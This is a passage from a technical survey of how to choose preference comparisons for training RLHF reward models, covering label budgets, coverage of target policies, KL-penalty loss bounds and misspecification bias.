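labels are necessary on average, where w_B is the Fisher weight at the largest reward gap in the pool. For near ties, 8w_B is 2. It falls to 0.14 if the largest gap is 4, and to 0.02 if it is 6, so the lower bound is much weaker for pools with lopsided pairs. The comparison also leaves out the warm-up and the other costs of covering the pool. "Nearly optimal" thus applies to the part of the cost that depends on the gaps, which is the smaller part unless some gaps are tiny.

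Zhao and Jun also propose a much simpler greedy method. After each label, the developer asks about the pair with the largest value of

confidence width − |estimated reward gap|.

This is the amount by which a pair's interval must shrink before it excludes zero. A pair whose order is already clear has a negative value, so the developer stops asking about it.

They illustrate the advantage with d pairs that each depend on a separate weight. The reward gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small ε. Always asking about the pair with the widest interval, as Das and colleagues do, spreads the labels almost evenly and takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while the greedy method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, reducing the standard error to half the gap takes 1,600 labels on the close pair and about 20 on each of the others. The total is about 3,600 labels, compared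 with 160,000 if every pair gets 1,600.

The proof applies the bound for fixed questions to a method that chooses questions based on the answers. This weakness can probably be repaired here, because every pair has its own weight and can therefore have its own one-dimensional confidence bound that holds for any number of labels. Zhao and Jun give no guarantee for the greedy method when pairs share features.

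### Whether labels on near ties are worth paying for

Annotators disagree most about near ties, so the labels on these pairs are the least reliable guide to which response is better. At a gap of 0.1, the better response wins only 52.5% of the time. Concentrating on these pairs may therefore seem wasteful.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's Fisher weight is highest when the two responses have equal reward. Ordering a nearly tied pair therefore takes many labels only because the gap in reward is small.

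Careless answers don't reverse this conclusion. If annotators pick at random on a tenth of all comparisons, a label on a tied pair loses 19% of its information, while a label on a pair with a gap of 4 loses 77%. The loss is larger at a wide gap because the information about its size comes mainly from the rare answers that favor the worse response, and most of those are now random clicks.

A design can also aim to resolve a near tie without asking for a direct comparison of the two options. In Soare and colleagues' benchmark, the best way to separate the two leading options was to measure a third.

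Systematic errors are a more serious problem. Suppose the developer wants a reward that ignores length, but annotators favour longer responses by 0.1 in reward. The annotators will tend to choose the wrong response whenever it is longer and the true gap is below 0.1, and more labels will only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong order. A linear reward that can't represent the true gaps exactly has the same effect. Gap weighting assigns the most labels to the pairs whose order such errors are most likely to reverse, and the confidence intervals don't account for these errors.

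Mistakes on these pairs also matter little. If two responses differ by 0.001 in reward, choosing the worse one loses only 0.001, yet gap weighting would give that pair a million times the weight of a pair with a gap of 1. An exact tie would keep Zhao and Jun's main stage running forever, so their lower bound assumes there are no ties.

A simple remedy is to treat every gap below some floor as equal to the floor. Fiez and colleagues note that RAGE can stop early with an option close enough to the best. In the nine-response example, a floor of 1/8 reduces the labels needed by the gap-weighted best-versus-rest design from 6,300 to 3,200, but the learned reward may then rank the top two responses in the wrong order. The floor should be at least as large as the systematic error the developer expects, because precision below that level has no value.

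### One winner or a full ranking

Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model only by the response it ranks first. If a prompt has three responses, a model that picks the best one has zero simple regret even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order. They argue that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the responses.

Zhao and Jun also object that simple regret depends only on the worst prompt, and that existing guarantees ignore how hard a particular problem is. The second objection is fair for the bounds of Scheid and colleagues and of Das and colleagues, but not for RAGE, whose label count depends on the actual gaps. Zhao and Jun's own criterion is also a worst case, over pairs instead of prompts.

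The main argument for aiming at the best response is that a full ranking takes more labels. For the nine evenly spaced rewards used earlier, the table shows how many labels each design needs to bring the standard error down to half the gap, first on the eight pairs that include the best response and then on all 36 pairs.

| Design | Labels to find the best response | Labels to order every pair |
|---|---|---|
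| Equal shares on all 36 pairs | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Best-versus-rest without gap weights | 25,600 | 41,000 |
| Best against each rival, shares proportional to 1/gap² | 6,300 | 707,000 |
| Equal shares on the eight neighbouring pairs | 33,000 | 33,000 |

The design that finds the best response with 6,300 labels is of little use for ranking the others. With that many labels, the standard error on the difference between the last two responses is about five times their gap, so the learned reward has only a 57% chance of ordering them correctly. A developer who wants the full ranking needs enough labels to order all eight close pairs of neighbours, seven of which don't include the best response.

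The last row also shows how much the goal affects the choice of questions. The chain of neighbouring pairs needed eight times as many labels as equal shares when the goal was a standard error of 0.2 on every pair. For ordering the responses, the two designs are equally good. The ends of the chain have a variance of 64, but their gap is also eight times as large, so their order is never in doubt. A mixture of the two designs would need somewhat fewer labels than either. (Like the winner-finding design, the chain requires knowing the ranking in advance, so a developer could only approach it in rounds.)

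Neither goal guarantees that the learned reward gets the size of a gap right. A pair with a true gap of 4 passes the test with a standard error of 2, so its estimated gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 8. This error is harmless if the developer only uses the reward to select or rank existing responses, but if training weighs the reward against something else, such as the model's distance from its starting point, an overestimated gap would move the model too far.

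Whether the order of the losing responses is worth learning depends on how the developer uses the reward. To pick one response from a fixed pool, the developer needs only the winner. During training, however, a language model learns from the rewards of responses it writes itself, which may all be worse than the best response in the pool. The order among mediocre responses then determines how the model improves, while identifying the best response may only require distinguishing between two that the model almost never writes.

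## The case for aiming at the responses a trained policy will give

Training uses only the scores of responses that the language model writes, so an error in a response's score affects training only as often as the model writes that response. Some researchers therefore want a design to weight each error by how often the trained policy will produce the responses involved. Under this weighting, the worst pair and the closest contest matter only if the policy writes those responses.

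### Averaging over the policy's own responses

Let π be a policy and let μₓ be the average feature vector of its responses to prompt x. The within-prompt feature covariance of π is

V(π) = E[ (φ(x, a) − μₓ)(φ(x, a) − μₓ)ᵀ ],

where the average runs over prompts x and over responses a drawn from π. The average criterion chooses the design λ that minimises

trace( M(λ)⁻¹V(π) ).

To see what this measures, draw two responses to the same prompt independently from π. Their difference vector z is the difference of two independent deviations from μₓ, so the cross terms average to zero and E[zzᵀ] = 2V(π). Therefore

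E[ zᵀM⁻¹z ] = trace( M⁻¹E[zzᵀ] ) = 2 trace( M⁻¹V(π) ),

and the criterion is half the mean prediction variance of a pair drawn from π. Like Yu, Bi and Tresp's criterion, it averages over targets instead of taking the worst one.

The usual training objective leads to the same quantity. RLHF typically maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved. The best policy under this objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the learned reward has small errors, a second-order expansion puts the loss at about 1/(2β) times the variance of the error among the policy's responses to a prompt. With equal Fisher weights w and n labels, the expected loss is then about

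trace( M⁻¹V(π) ) / (2βnw).

The expansion is accurate only when errors are well below β. Kim and colleagues set β to 0.1 and 0.05 in their DPO experiments, so a standard error of 0.2 is too large for the formula to predict the loss reliably.

The division of labels that minimizes frequency-weighted error need not match the frequencies. Suppose there are two kinds of prompt, which make up 90% and 10% of the traffic. Each has two equally likely responses, and the two difference vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Dividing the labels 90:10 gives a traffic-weighted variance of 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. Dividing them equally, as a G-optimal design does, also gives 2, so matching the traffic has no advantage on average. The best division here is proportional to the square roots of the frequencies, or 75:25. It lowers the average variance to 1.6, which saves only 20% of the labels compared with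 the G-optimal design.

The criterion also ignores any response the policy never gives. If a policy always gives the same response to each prompt, V(π) is zero, the best possible value, for every design, even if a much better response exists.

### Three responses out of nine

In the nine-response example, suppose the trained policy uses only three of the responses, each a third of the time. Splitting the labels equally among their three pairs is G-optimal for those pairs. The pairs span two dimensions, so each has variance 2, and a standard error of 0.2 takes 200 labels instead of the 800 needed for all 36 pairs. Comparing each of the three with a fourth response instead would produce only a third as much conductance per label, so indirect comparisons don't help.

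(The average criterion equals 2/3 for this design. Two independent draws from the policy are the same response a third of the time, and such a pair has no variance, so the mean prediction variance is 4/3.)

These 200 labels carry no information about the other six responses. If one of those six is better than all three the policy uses, the developer will not find out.

A mixed design avoids this by reserving a share s of the labels for the three policy pairs and spreading the rest evenly over all 36 pairs. The variance is 8/(1 + 3s) for each policy pair and 8/(1 − s) for each pair among the other six responses, which is the largest variance of any pair.

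| Share reserved for the three policy pairs | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 on those pairs | Labels for 0.2 on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 800 |
| 25% | 457 | 1,067 |
| 50% | 320 | 1,600 |
| 75% | 246 | 3,200 |
| 100% | 200 | No number is enough |

An equal mixture gives the policy pairs a variance of 3.2, below the general guarantee of 4, and every pair a variance of at most 16. With 320 labels, the standard error between a response that the policy uses and one that it doesn't is about 0.38, so an unused response that was better by 1 would probably be noticeable. This protection requires 120 extra labels.

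### How well the labels cover a target policy

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset, have their own way of measuring whether the labels suit a policy. Zhu and colleagues analyse a pessimistic method that uses a confidence region of weight vectors around the maximum-likelihood fit. For each policy, the method finds the lowest average reward, relative to a fixed reference, that any weight vector in the region gives. It then picks the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

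Let J(π) be a policy's true reward relative to the reference, L(π) its lower bound, π* the target policy and π̂ the policy that the method picks. If the confidence region contains the true weights, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*).

The first step holds because L never exceeds J, and the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The loss therefore depends on the uncertainty about the target policy alone. Let u be the average feature vector of π* minus that of the reference. When the labels determine uᵀθ, the bound is

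loss ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) × √( uᵀM⁻¹u ),

where C depends on how lopsided the comparisons can be. The last factor is the coverage term, and its square is the prediction variance of the single target u.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the coverage term can be infinite without a reference vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

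Zhu and colleagues also show why pessimism helps. In an example with four responses, picking the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels there are, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks as 1/√n. Plain maximisation does badly because it favours responses with high estimates, and a rarely compared response can get one by luck. But pessimism can't remove the dependence on coverage. Every method loses an amount of order Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ.

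Suppose the reference is the average of one fixed response per prompt, and annotators can compare that response with the target policy's response. Then u is an average of difference vectors from comparisons annotators can make, so γ(u) is at most 1, and a design for u alone has a variance of at most 1. A D-optimal design guarantees only a variance of at most d. Through the coverage term, aiming at the right policy could therefore reduce the number of labels the bound requires by a factor of up to d.

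This comparison favors the targeted design because u averages over prompts before the error is measured. A reward that is 0.5 too high on half the prompts and 0.5 too low on the rest can have zero error on u. The average criterion squares the errors before averaging them, so they can't cancel.

The same idea extends beyond linear rewards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare two errors for each candidate reward function r:

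C(π) = max over r of (mean error of r on the gap between target and reference responses) / (root-mean-square error of r on labelled pairs),

or zero if that is negative. A large value means that some reward function fits the labelled pairs well but misjudges the target policy. For linear rewards, C(π) is at most √(uᵀM⁻¹u). The number of labels needed for a given loss grows with C(π)². If the target is itself the reference policy, the coefficient is zero, so the pessimistic policy should do at least as well as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend taking the reference from the data.

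If nothing limits the shape of the reward function, C(π)² can be as large as the greatest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. This ratio can be enormous for long texts. If each of 100 words is 1.1 times as likely under the target policy as in the data, the whole response is about 13,800 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that the dependence on whole-response ratios is unavoidable in general. The coefficient can be much smaller when responses share features, because labels on one response then give information about others.

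Later offline methods still depend on coverage. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates Zhan and colleagues' coefficient for prompts and responses, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a finite ratio between the optimal policy and the data over whole trajectories.

### The target depends on the answers

One objection is that aiming a design at the trained policy is circular, because the policy depends on the learned reward, which depends on labels the developer has not yet collected. A developer who already knew the best policy would not need a reward model.

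Collecting labels in rounds, each on the current policy's responses, only partly solves this. If early labels overrate a response, the policy produces it more often, and later labels correct the mistake. But if they underrate a response, the policy stops producing it, and later labels may never reveal the mistake.

The starting model is a target available in advance, but its usefulness depends on how far training moves the policy. Best-of-16 sampling draws 16 responses from the starting model and keeps the highest-scoring one. No response can become more than 16 times as likely, so V(π) is at most 16V(π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. If annotators compare pairs drawn from π₀, the mean prediction variance is d for such pairs and at most 16d for pairs from the best-of-16 policy. Training with a KL penalty allows much larger changes. If rewards vary by 1 and β is 0.1, a response can become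 up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely.

Kim and colleagues study when labelling in rounds works. They measure coverage by the smallest number C for which V(π*) is at most C × V(π), where π is the policy that supplies the questions. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case if all the labels are on responses from the starting model. If each round uses fresh labels on responses from the current policy, about log(R/ε) rounds are enough, each with a batch on the order of max(C, R²/ε²). R limits the length of the policy's weight vector, and these figures omit factors for the dimension and the feature covariance. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. But each batch must be at least on the order of C, which can grow exponentially with R.

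### A fixed design as insurance

To remove the dependence on C, Kim and colleagues mix the current policy with the fixed sampler behind their d² bound, which they call a preferential G-optimal design. Its construction has three steps:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest variance of a response's features measured from their mean.
2. Subtract each prompt's mean from its features, and compute one G-optimal design over all prompt–response combinations.
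3. Keep only the prompt shares from that global design, and draw the responses to each prompt from its own distribution in step 1.

Step 1 follows from the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem once we add a constant feature of 1 to every response. The theorem gives a largest variance of d + 1 for the extended features, and the constant accounts for exactly 1 of this, leaving d for the centred features.

Let ψ be the centred features of a response, Vₓ the covariance for prompt x under step 1, and V_g the average of the Vₓ under the shares from step 3. Step 1 ensures that ψψᵀ is at most d × Vₓ for every response. Averaging over the global design shows that its information matrix is at most d × V_g. The global design keeps every variance at or below d, and using V_g instead of its information matrix multiplies the variance by at most d, so

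ψᵀV_g⁻¹ψ ≤ d².

This bound applies to the centred features of a single response. Comparing two independent draws from the sampler gives the information matrix M = 2V_g, so the prediction variance of a pair is at most 2d².

The bound is often pessimistic. If the responses to each prompt span at most m directions, step 1 gives m instead of d, and the combined bound becomes m × d. With 12 responses per prompt and 4,096 features, m is at most 11, so the bound is about 45,000 instead of 16.8 million. In the nine-response example, the sampler draws responses uniformly, and the centred variance is 8. A pair's prediction variance is 9 instead of 8, because the sampler pairs a response with itself in one draw out of nine.

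Kim and colleagues leave open whether d² can be reduced to order d when the distributions from step 1 are fixed. A designer who can adjust the shares and the distributions together can achieve d by choosing the joint distribution π that maximises det V(π). Moving a small fraction of the draws to one response changes log det V(π) at the rate ψᵀV(π)⁻¹ψ − d. At the maximum, this rate can't be positive, so every centred variance is at most d. A prompt with no share has no mean of its own, but centring its features on the middle of the smallest ball that contains them, with distances measured by V(π)⁻¹, gives the same bound. The disadvantage is that the optimisation is larger, because the prompts can no longer be handled separately.

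Training has two rounds. In each, the sampling distribution is an equal mixture of the fixed design and the current policy, which is the starting model in round one and the newly trained model in round two. After each round, the developer uses DPO to fit a new policy to that round's labels.

The design's half of the first round limits the error on every response. If the weight vector's error, measured by V_g, is at most ε, then every response's log-probability ratio between the target and the new policy is at most about 2dε. So when ε is at most of order 1/d, every response is at most a constant factor less likely under the new policy than under the target. The policy's own half of the second round then covers the target to within a constant factor, so a small error on the policy's responses implies a small error on the target's.

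Kim and colleagues conclude that, up to logarithms, each round needs on the order of

dR²/ε²

labels for an error of ε measured by V(π*), provided that β is of order 1/R. The squared error is the mean squared error of the log-probability weights under the target policy, the kind of error that the average criterion measures. The coverage ratio C no longer appears. They contrast this with an earlier exploration algorithm that needs at least about d rounds and a new exploration policy after each.

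Requiring ε to be at most of order 1/d raises the minimum number of labels to the order of d³R², or about 69 billion × R² with 4,096 features. The joint design above would relax the condition to order 1/√d and lower the minimum to the order of d²R², or about 17 million × R². Both figures leave out constants. Kim and colleagues' experiments test on-policy training without the fixed design, so they provide no direct evidence on how much the design helps.

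### Asking what separates plausible policies

Another response to the circularity is to aim at several policies that might turn out to be best. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it after every answer. They draw reward functions from this distribution and train a policy for each, which produces a set of candidates. Each query then takes two choices:

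1. Find the two candidate policies whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain.
2. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about that difference.

With a Gaussian reward model and answers that are linear in the rewards with Gaussian noise, both choices reduce to variances. The target v is the difference between the two policies' average features. If A is the current information matrix and σ² the noise in an answer, then asking question z reduces the variance of the target by

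(zᵀA⁻¹v)² / (σ² + zᵀA⁻¹z).

The numerator has the same form as the term used to choose the next query in a transductive design, so the method is a greedy transductive design whose target changes as answers arrive.

In Lindner and colleagues' illustration, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The two routes that could be best both pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Learning all the rewards equally well would take four questions instead of two.

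Lindner and colleagues choose queries to estimate the difference in reward between candidate policies, rather than to identify the best one, so they use no queries to separate nearly equal candidates. In simulated tasks, including driving and robot control, they report performance similar to or better than that of earlier methods with significantly fewer queries.

The main drawback is the computation needed to train the candidates. Lindner and colleagues reduce it by updating the candidates only at intervals and starting from the previous versions, but even a few extra training runs would be expensive for a large language model. The method also assumes that the candidates include a policy close to the best one. If none of them produces a particular good response, questions about that response will not look useful.

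Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train only one new policy per round. They fit the reward, add random noise that is largest in the directions with the least information, and train a policy on the noisy reward. An annotator then compares one of its trajectories (sequences of actions) with one from the previous round's policy. The noise replaces a search for the two policies whose difference is most uncertain, because that search is computationally intractable in general. Over T rounds, total regret grows as √(d³T/w_min), up to logarithmic factors, where w_min is the smallest possible Fisher weight.

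A second version of this algorithm centres the random reward on zero instead of on the fitted reward. It therefore chooses policies without using current estimates of which behaviour is good, and explores only to reduce uncertainty. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also propose collecting batches of trajectory pairs and using a greedy optimal design to select which pairs to label, so that annotators can answer a batch in parallel.

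Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both questions and annotators by D-optimality, without using the trained policy in the design. Their Fisher weights reflect each annotator's reliability on a topic. To handle the shift towards the optimal policy, they then train pessimistically on the learned reward, and they prove that the loss shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithms. This avoids guessing the target, but the coverage term remains in any pessimistic guarantee of Zhu and colleagues' form. Pessimism limits the harm from directions that the labels cover poorly, but more labels are needed to learn whether those directions lead to better responses.

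## What a uniform error bound is worth once a policy is trained on the reward

The extra labels needed to cover every pair are worthwhile only if training needs a bound ε on the error of every within-prompt reward difference in the pool. Under such a bound, the most a policy can lose depends on how the developer turns the reward into a policy.

### From reward error to policy loss

Picking the response with the highest learned reward loses at most ε on any prompt, by the same step that begins ODPO's regret bound.

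With a KL penalty, the loss is often much smaller. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward, π̂ the best policy under the learned reward, and Δ(a) the learned reward of response a minus its true reward. Then π̂ is π* reweighted by exp(Δ/β), and the loss in penalised reward is β times the KL divergence of π̂ from π*. Let πₜ be π* reweighted by exp(tΔ/β), which moves from π* to π̂ as t goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating along this path gives

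loss = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t × Var(Δ under πₜ) dt.

If no two errors on the same prompt differ by more than ε, the variance is at most ε²/4 and the loss is at most

ε² / (8β).

For ε = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.05. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, express the loss through the same variance. Their lemma omits the factor t, so the equality they state holds only as an upper bound, which would give ε²/(4β).

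The bound is nearly tight. Suppose the starting model produces responses A and B equally often, A is better by 0.13, and the learned reward overrates B by 0.2 relative to A. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy produces B 21% of the time. The trained policy produces it 67% of the time, for a loss of 0.047.

The penalised loss also never exceeds ε, so the quadratic bound is smaller only when ε is below 8β. For the nine nearly tied responses, 800 labels give a standard error of 0.2 on each pair, but the 95% uniform bound over all 36 pairs is about 0.64, so the penalised loss at β = 0.1 is guaranteed to be at most 0.51. Reducing the uniform bound to 0.2 takes about 8,200 labels. Ten times the labels therefore cut the bound on the penalised loss by a factor of ten, but the bound for picking the top response by a factor of only about three.

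The quadratic bound also depends on which policy the penalty measures distance from. Kim and colleagues point out that if each of K training rounds penalises distance from the previous round's policy, the tilts compound, and the final policy is the same as after a single round with coefficient β/K. After five rounds at β = 0.1, the effective coefficient is 0.02. For ε = 0.2, the quadratic bound is then 0.25, which is worse than the simple bound of ε.

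### The worst policy and the worst pair

A developer who doesn't know which responses the policy will write can prepare for the worst policy. Suppose first that an adversary may choose any distribution over the pairs in the pool. The average prediction variance is largest when the adversary always chooses the pair with the largest variance. Minimising the worst average is therefore exactly the G-optimal problem, whose optimal value is d.

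A real policy draws its responses independently, so two draws are sometimes the same response and contribute no variance. If a policy splits its probability equally between the two responses of the worst pair, the average variance is half the largest. For any policy over K responses, the average is at most 1 − 1/K times the largest. Under the equal-shares design for the nine responses, the largest pair variance is 8, and the worst policy produces all nine equally often, for an average of 7.1. Under the chain design, the worst policy produces only the two end responses, and the average is 32.

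With independent draws, every design has some policy whose average variance is at least d/2, while the G-optimal design keeps every policy's average at or below d, so no other design can be more than twice as good against the worst policy. This favours covering every pair when the policy is unknown, but the argument also allows all the traffic to go to the worst prompt. A developer who knows how often each prompt occurs only needs to guard against the worst policy at those frequencies, and can give rare prompts fewer labels.

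### Errors that barely affect training

A policy can perform well even if the learned reward satisfies none of these bounds. For example, a learned reward that doubles every true gap between responses can have huge errors and still give the best response to every prompt the highest score. With a KL penalty, the loss depends only on errors among responses that policies between π* and π̂ generate.

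Zhao, Ye and colleagues turn this into a two-stage method. The first stage collects labels on the starting model's responses until the reward error is at most β everywhere. Then no policy on the path from π* to the final π̂ makes any response more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the first-stage policy does. The second stage collects labels on the first-stage policy's own responses, and estimating rewards precisely on those is enough for a small final loss. The two stages need labels in proportion to D²/β² and 1/(β × loss), where D² measures how well the starting model covers the features. Both counts are also multiplied by the complexity of the reward class and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Because the two counts are added, D² does not multiply the number of labels needed to make the final loss small.

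This supports aiming for a uniform error bound, but only down to an error of about β. After that, further labels should go to responses sampled from the policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues note that a G-optimal design would make D² of order d. A language model's own responses may cover the features much less well, so a designed query pool would help most in the first stage.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that even the first stage can in principle be avoided. Their method trains pessimistically, and the number of labels it needs depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy, rather than every policy. For a linear reward, their measure of coverage is a trace of the same form as the average criterion, with the optimal policy as the target. They also prove that, with a KL penalty,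 some dependence on this coverage is unavoidable. The result favours policy targets, but the developer doesn't know the optimal policy when choosing the questions.

Changing the penalty removes that difficulty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues find that for a class of penalties with stronger curvature than KL, a small loss requires no coverage condition at all. The chi-squared penalty is one example. It charges β/2 times the mean squared change in the ratio π/π₀, where π₀ is the starting model. If g is the difference between the ratios of the trained and ideal policies, then

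loss ≤ E[gΔ] − (β/2) E[g²] ≤ E[Δ²] / (2β),

with all averages over the starting model's responses. Only the error on responses the starting model already writes matters, and the developer can sample those before collecting any labels. With such a penalty, the right target is the average over the starting model's pairs, and there is no circularity.

Training may also stop well before it reaches the best policy for the learned reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual training method, which changes a response's score at a rate proportional to how often the model writes it. The paper proves that wrong rewards hardly change the trained policy if they fall on responses with a small enough starting probability, and that this threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. For example, if features have length at most 1, reward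 errors are at most 1 and training lasts one unit of time, then to limit the change to 5 percentage points, the theorem requires the wrongly scored responses to start with a total probability below about 1 in 220,000. Over that time, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most about 7, so the theorem covers only fairly light training.

Full optimisation, by contrast, can greatly amplify an error on a rare response. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the learned reward overrates one of them by 1, and the starting model generates that response once in 10,000 times. The best policy for the learned reward at β = 0.1 generates it 69% of the time and loses 0.57 of penalised reward. A policy gradient run might never find the response, but a long enough run would, as would best-of-n sampling with a large n. The case for covering responses that look irrelevant at the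 start is therefore stronger when a developer optimises harder.

It also matters whether the learned reward overrates or underrates a response. Shang and colleagues show that underrating a response is usually harmless if its learned reward is below the policy's average, unless it is the best response. Underrating a mediocre response can even speed up training, because the policy may otherwise settle on it for a long time. Their proofs assume a single prompt and exact gradients. They also found that accuracy scores that weight ranking errors by their likely harm typically predicted a trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. A variance criterion treats overrating and underrating alike, so it overstates the harm of some errors.

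### When the reward isn't exactly linear

A bigger problem for every design is that real rewards aren't linear in the features. Suppose the true reward difference for each pair in the pool is θᵀz + e(z), with |e(z)| at most η. Least squares with unlimited labels then gives

θ̂ = θ + M⁻¹ Σ λ(z) e(z) z.

The bias on a target v is therefore

|vᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ η Σ λ(z) |zᵀM⁻¹v| ≤ η √(vᵀM⁻¹v).

The last step holds because a mean absolute value never exceeds the root mean square, and Σ λ(z)(zᵀM⁻¹v)² equals vᵀM⁻¹v. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses this argument. For Bradley–Terry labels on nearly tied pairs, the argument holds to first order. The pair's own departure e(v) can add another η to the total error.

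At a prediction variance of 8, the bias is at most 2.8η, and at 64 it is at most 8η. With the chain design, the estimated gap between the two ends is wrong by the full 8η if annotators exaggerate every gap between neighbours by η. A G-optimal design for 4,096 features allows a bias of up to 64η.

More labels don't reduce the bias. For near ties, the standard error is 2√(variance/n), so it equals the bias bound when

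n = 4/η²,

whatever the target, the design or the dimension. At η = 0.05, that is 1,600 labels. The earlier budget of 410,000 labels for 4,096 features is worth spending in full only if the linear model is accurate to about 0.003, or if the actual bias is far below its bound.

The bias bound and the standard error are both proportional to the square root of the prediction variance, so the G-optimal design minimises the worst case of each. This is a second reason to cover every pair when the targets are unknown. When the target pair is known and annotators can compare it, putting all the labels on that pair is safest, because the fit then matches its true difference, however nonlinear the reward is. The earlier shortcut of asking about a pair with a difference vector twice as long needs fewer labels, but the estimate can be wrong by 1.5η.

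Lattimore and colleagues also show that a cleverer method can't generally avoid the factor of √d. In their construction, a learner measures, without noise, options whose features are nearly perpendicular. One option has a high reward and the others have none. A linear function fits every reward to within η, but the features hardly help the learner find the best option. With 4,096 features, finding an option within 8η of the best can take about 1,500 measurements, and getting within 2η can take about 10⁵⁵. A learner that accepts an error of order η√d needs a number of measurements that grows only slightly faster than d.

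Later work gives tighter bounds than this worst case for some sets of features. In *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, Maran and Szepesvári (2026) measure the amplification with a Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which a fitting method can magnify a bounded error. For a linear fit to comparisons, this constant is the largest value of Σ λ(z)|zᵀM⁻¹v| over the targets, which a developer can compute before collecting labels. It is 1.8 for the nine responses with equal shares, while the general bound is 2.8. Maran and Szepesvári prove that for certain smooth, wave-like features, the constant grows only logarithmically, while the general bound grows as a square root. They note that many standard kernels don't automatically meet their conditions, and there is no evidence that language-model features do. If the values of zᵀM⁻¹v are roughly normally distributed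 over the labelled pairs, the constant is still about 80% of the general bound.

The actual bias depends on how far the departures add up or cancel. If each e(z) is η or −η at random, independently of the other pairs, a design with equal shares on p pairs has a typical bias of η√(d/p) on a pair of variance d. For the nine responses that is 0.47η. Spreading labels over many different pairs therefore reduces the bias from random departures, and an optimal design with few pairs loses this advantage. Spreading labels doesn't protect against a consistent preference for, say, longer responses, because it shifts many pairs together.

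The amplification is also much milder on average. The root-mean-square bias of least squares over the labelled pairs, weighted by their shares of the labels, is at most η, with no factor of √d. Lattimore and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where training and test cases come from the same distribution. A developer gets this benefit by labelling pairs in the proportions in which the policy will produce them, but may lose it with a design that favours other pairs because they are more informative under the linear model.

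Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that if no case is more than C times as likely in use as in the training data, the mean squared bias can be C times η², even with infinite data. For best-of-16 sampling, C can be as high as 16. Suppose one candidate function is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, and another is wrong by slightly less than 0.4 on a sixteenth of the data and exactly right elsewhere. Least squares selects the second because its mean squared error on the training data is slightly lower. If the policy then produces only responses from that sixteenth, the error is nearly 0.4, although a function with an error of 0.1 was available.

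The remedy compares candidate functions only on the cases where they clearly disagree, so tiny improvements elsewhere can't offset a function's large errors in one region. This removes the factor C but requires searching over pairs of candidate functions, which would be hard with a large reward model. Collecting fresh labels on the policy's responses is a simpler way to keep C near 1. This is probably the best argument for policy targets, because it also applies when labels are plentiful.

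### When optimisation leaves the pool

All these bias bounds assume that the departure from linearity is at most η, which may not hold for a response outside the pool. If the new pair has γ = 3, a G-optimal design still bounds the fitted part of the bias by 3η√d, but the pair's own departure could be any size, and no variance calculation would reveal it.

Reward-model overoptimisation is the practical form of this problem. The policy's learned reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. The standard reference is a 2023 scaling study by Gao and colleagues. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the study measured the gap between the scores from the reward model used in training and a held-out reference model, for reward models of several sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes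 a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. It proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states, so that the scores adapt as the policy changes. A fixed set of comparisons would have had to include unhelpful apologies to correct the mistake, though one case can't settle the choice of target.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that overoptimisation comes mainly from reward errors on the best responses. They assume that the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the learned reward only rearranges them. Their formula then gives the true reward of the best KL-penalised policy for any rearrangement. The table applies this formula to two kinds of error.

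| Learned ranking | True reward at β = 0.1 | True reward at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Bottom 90% in reverse order | 0.64 | 0.97 |

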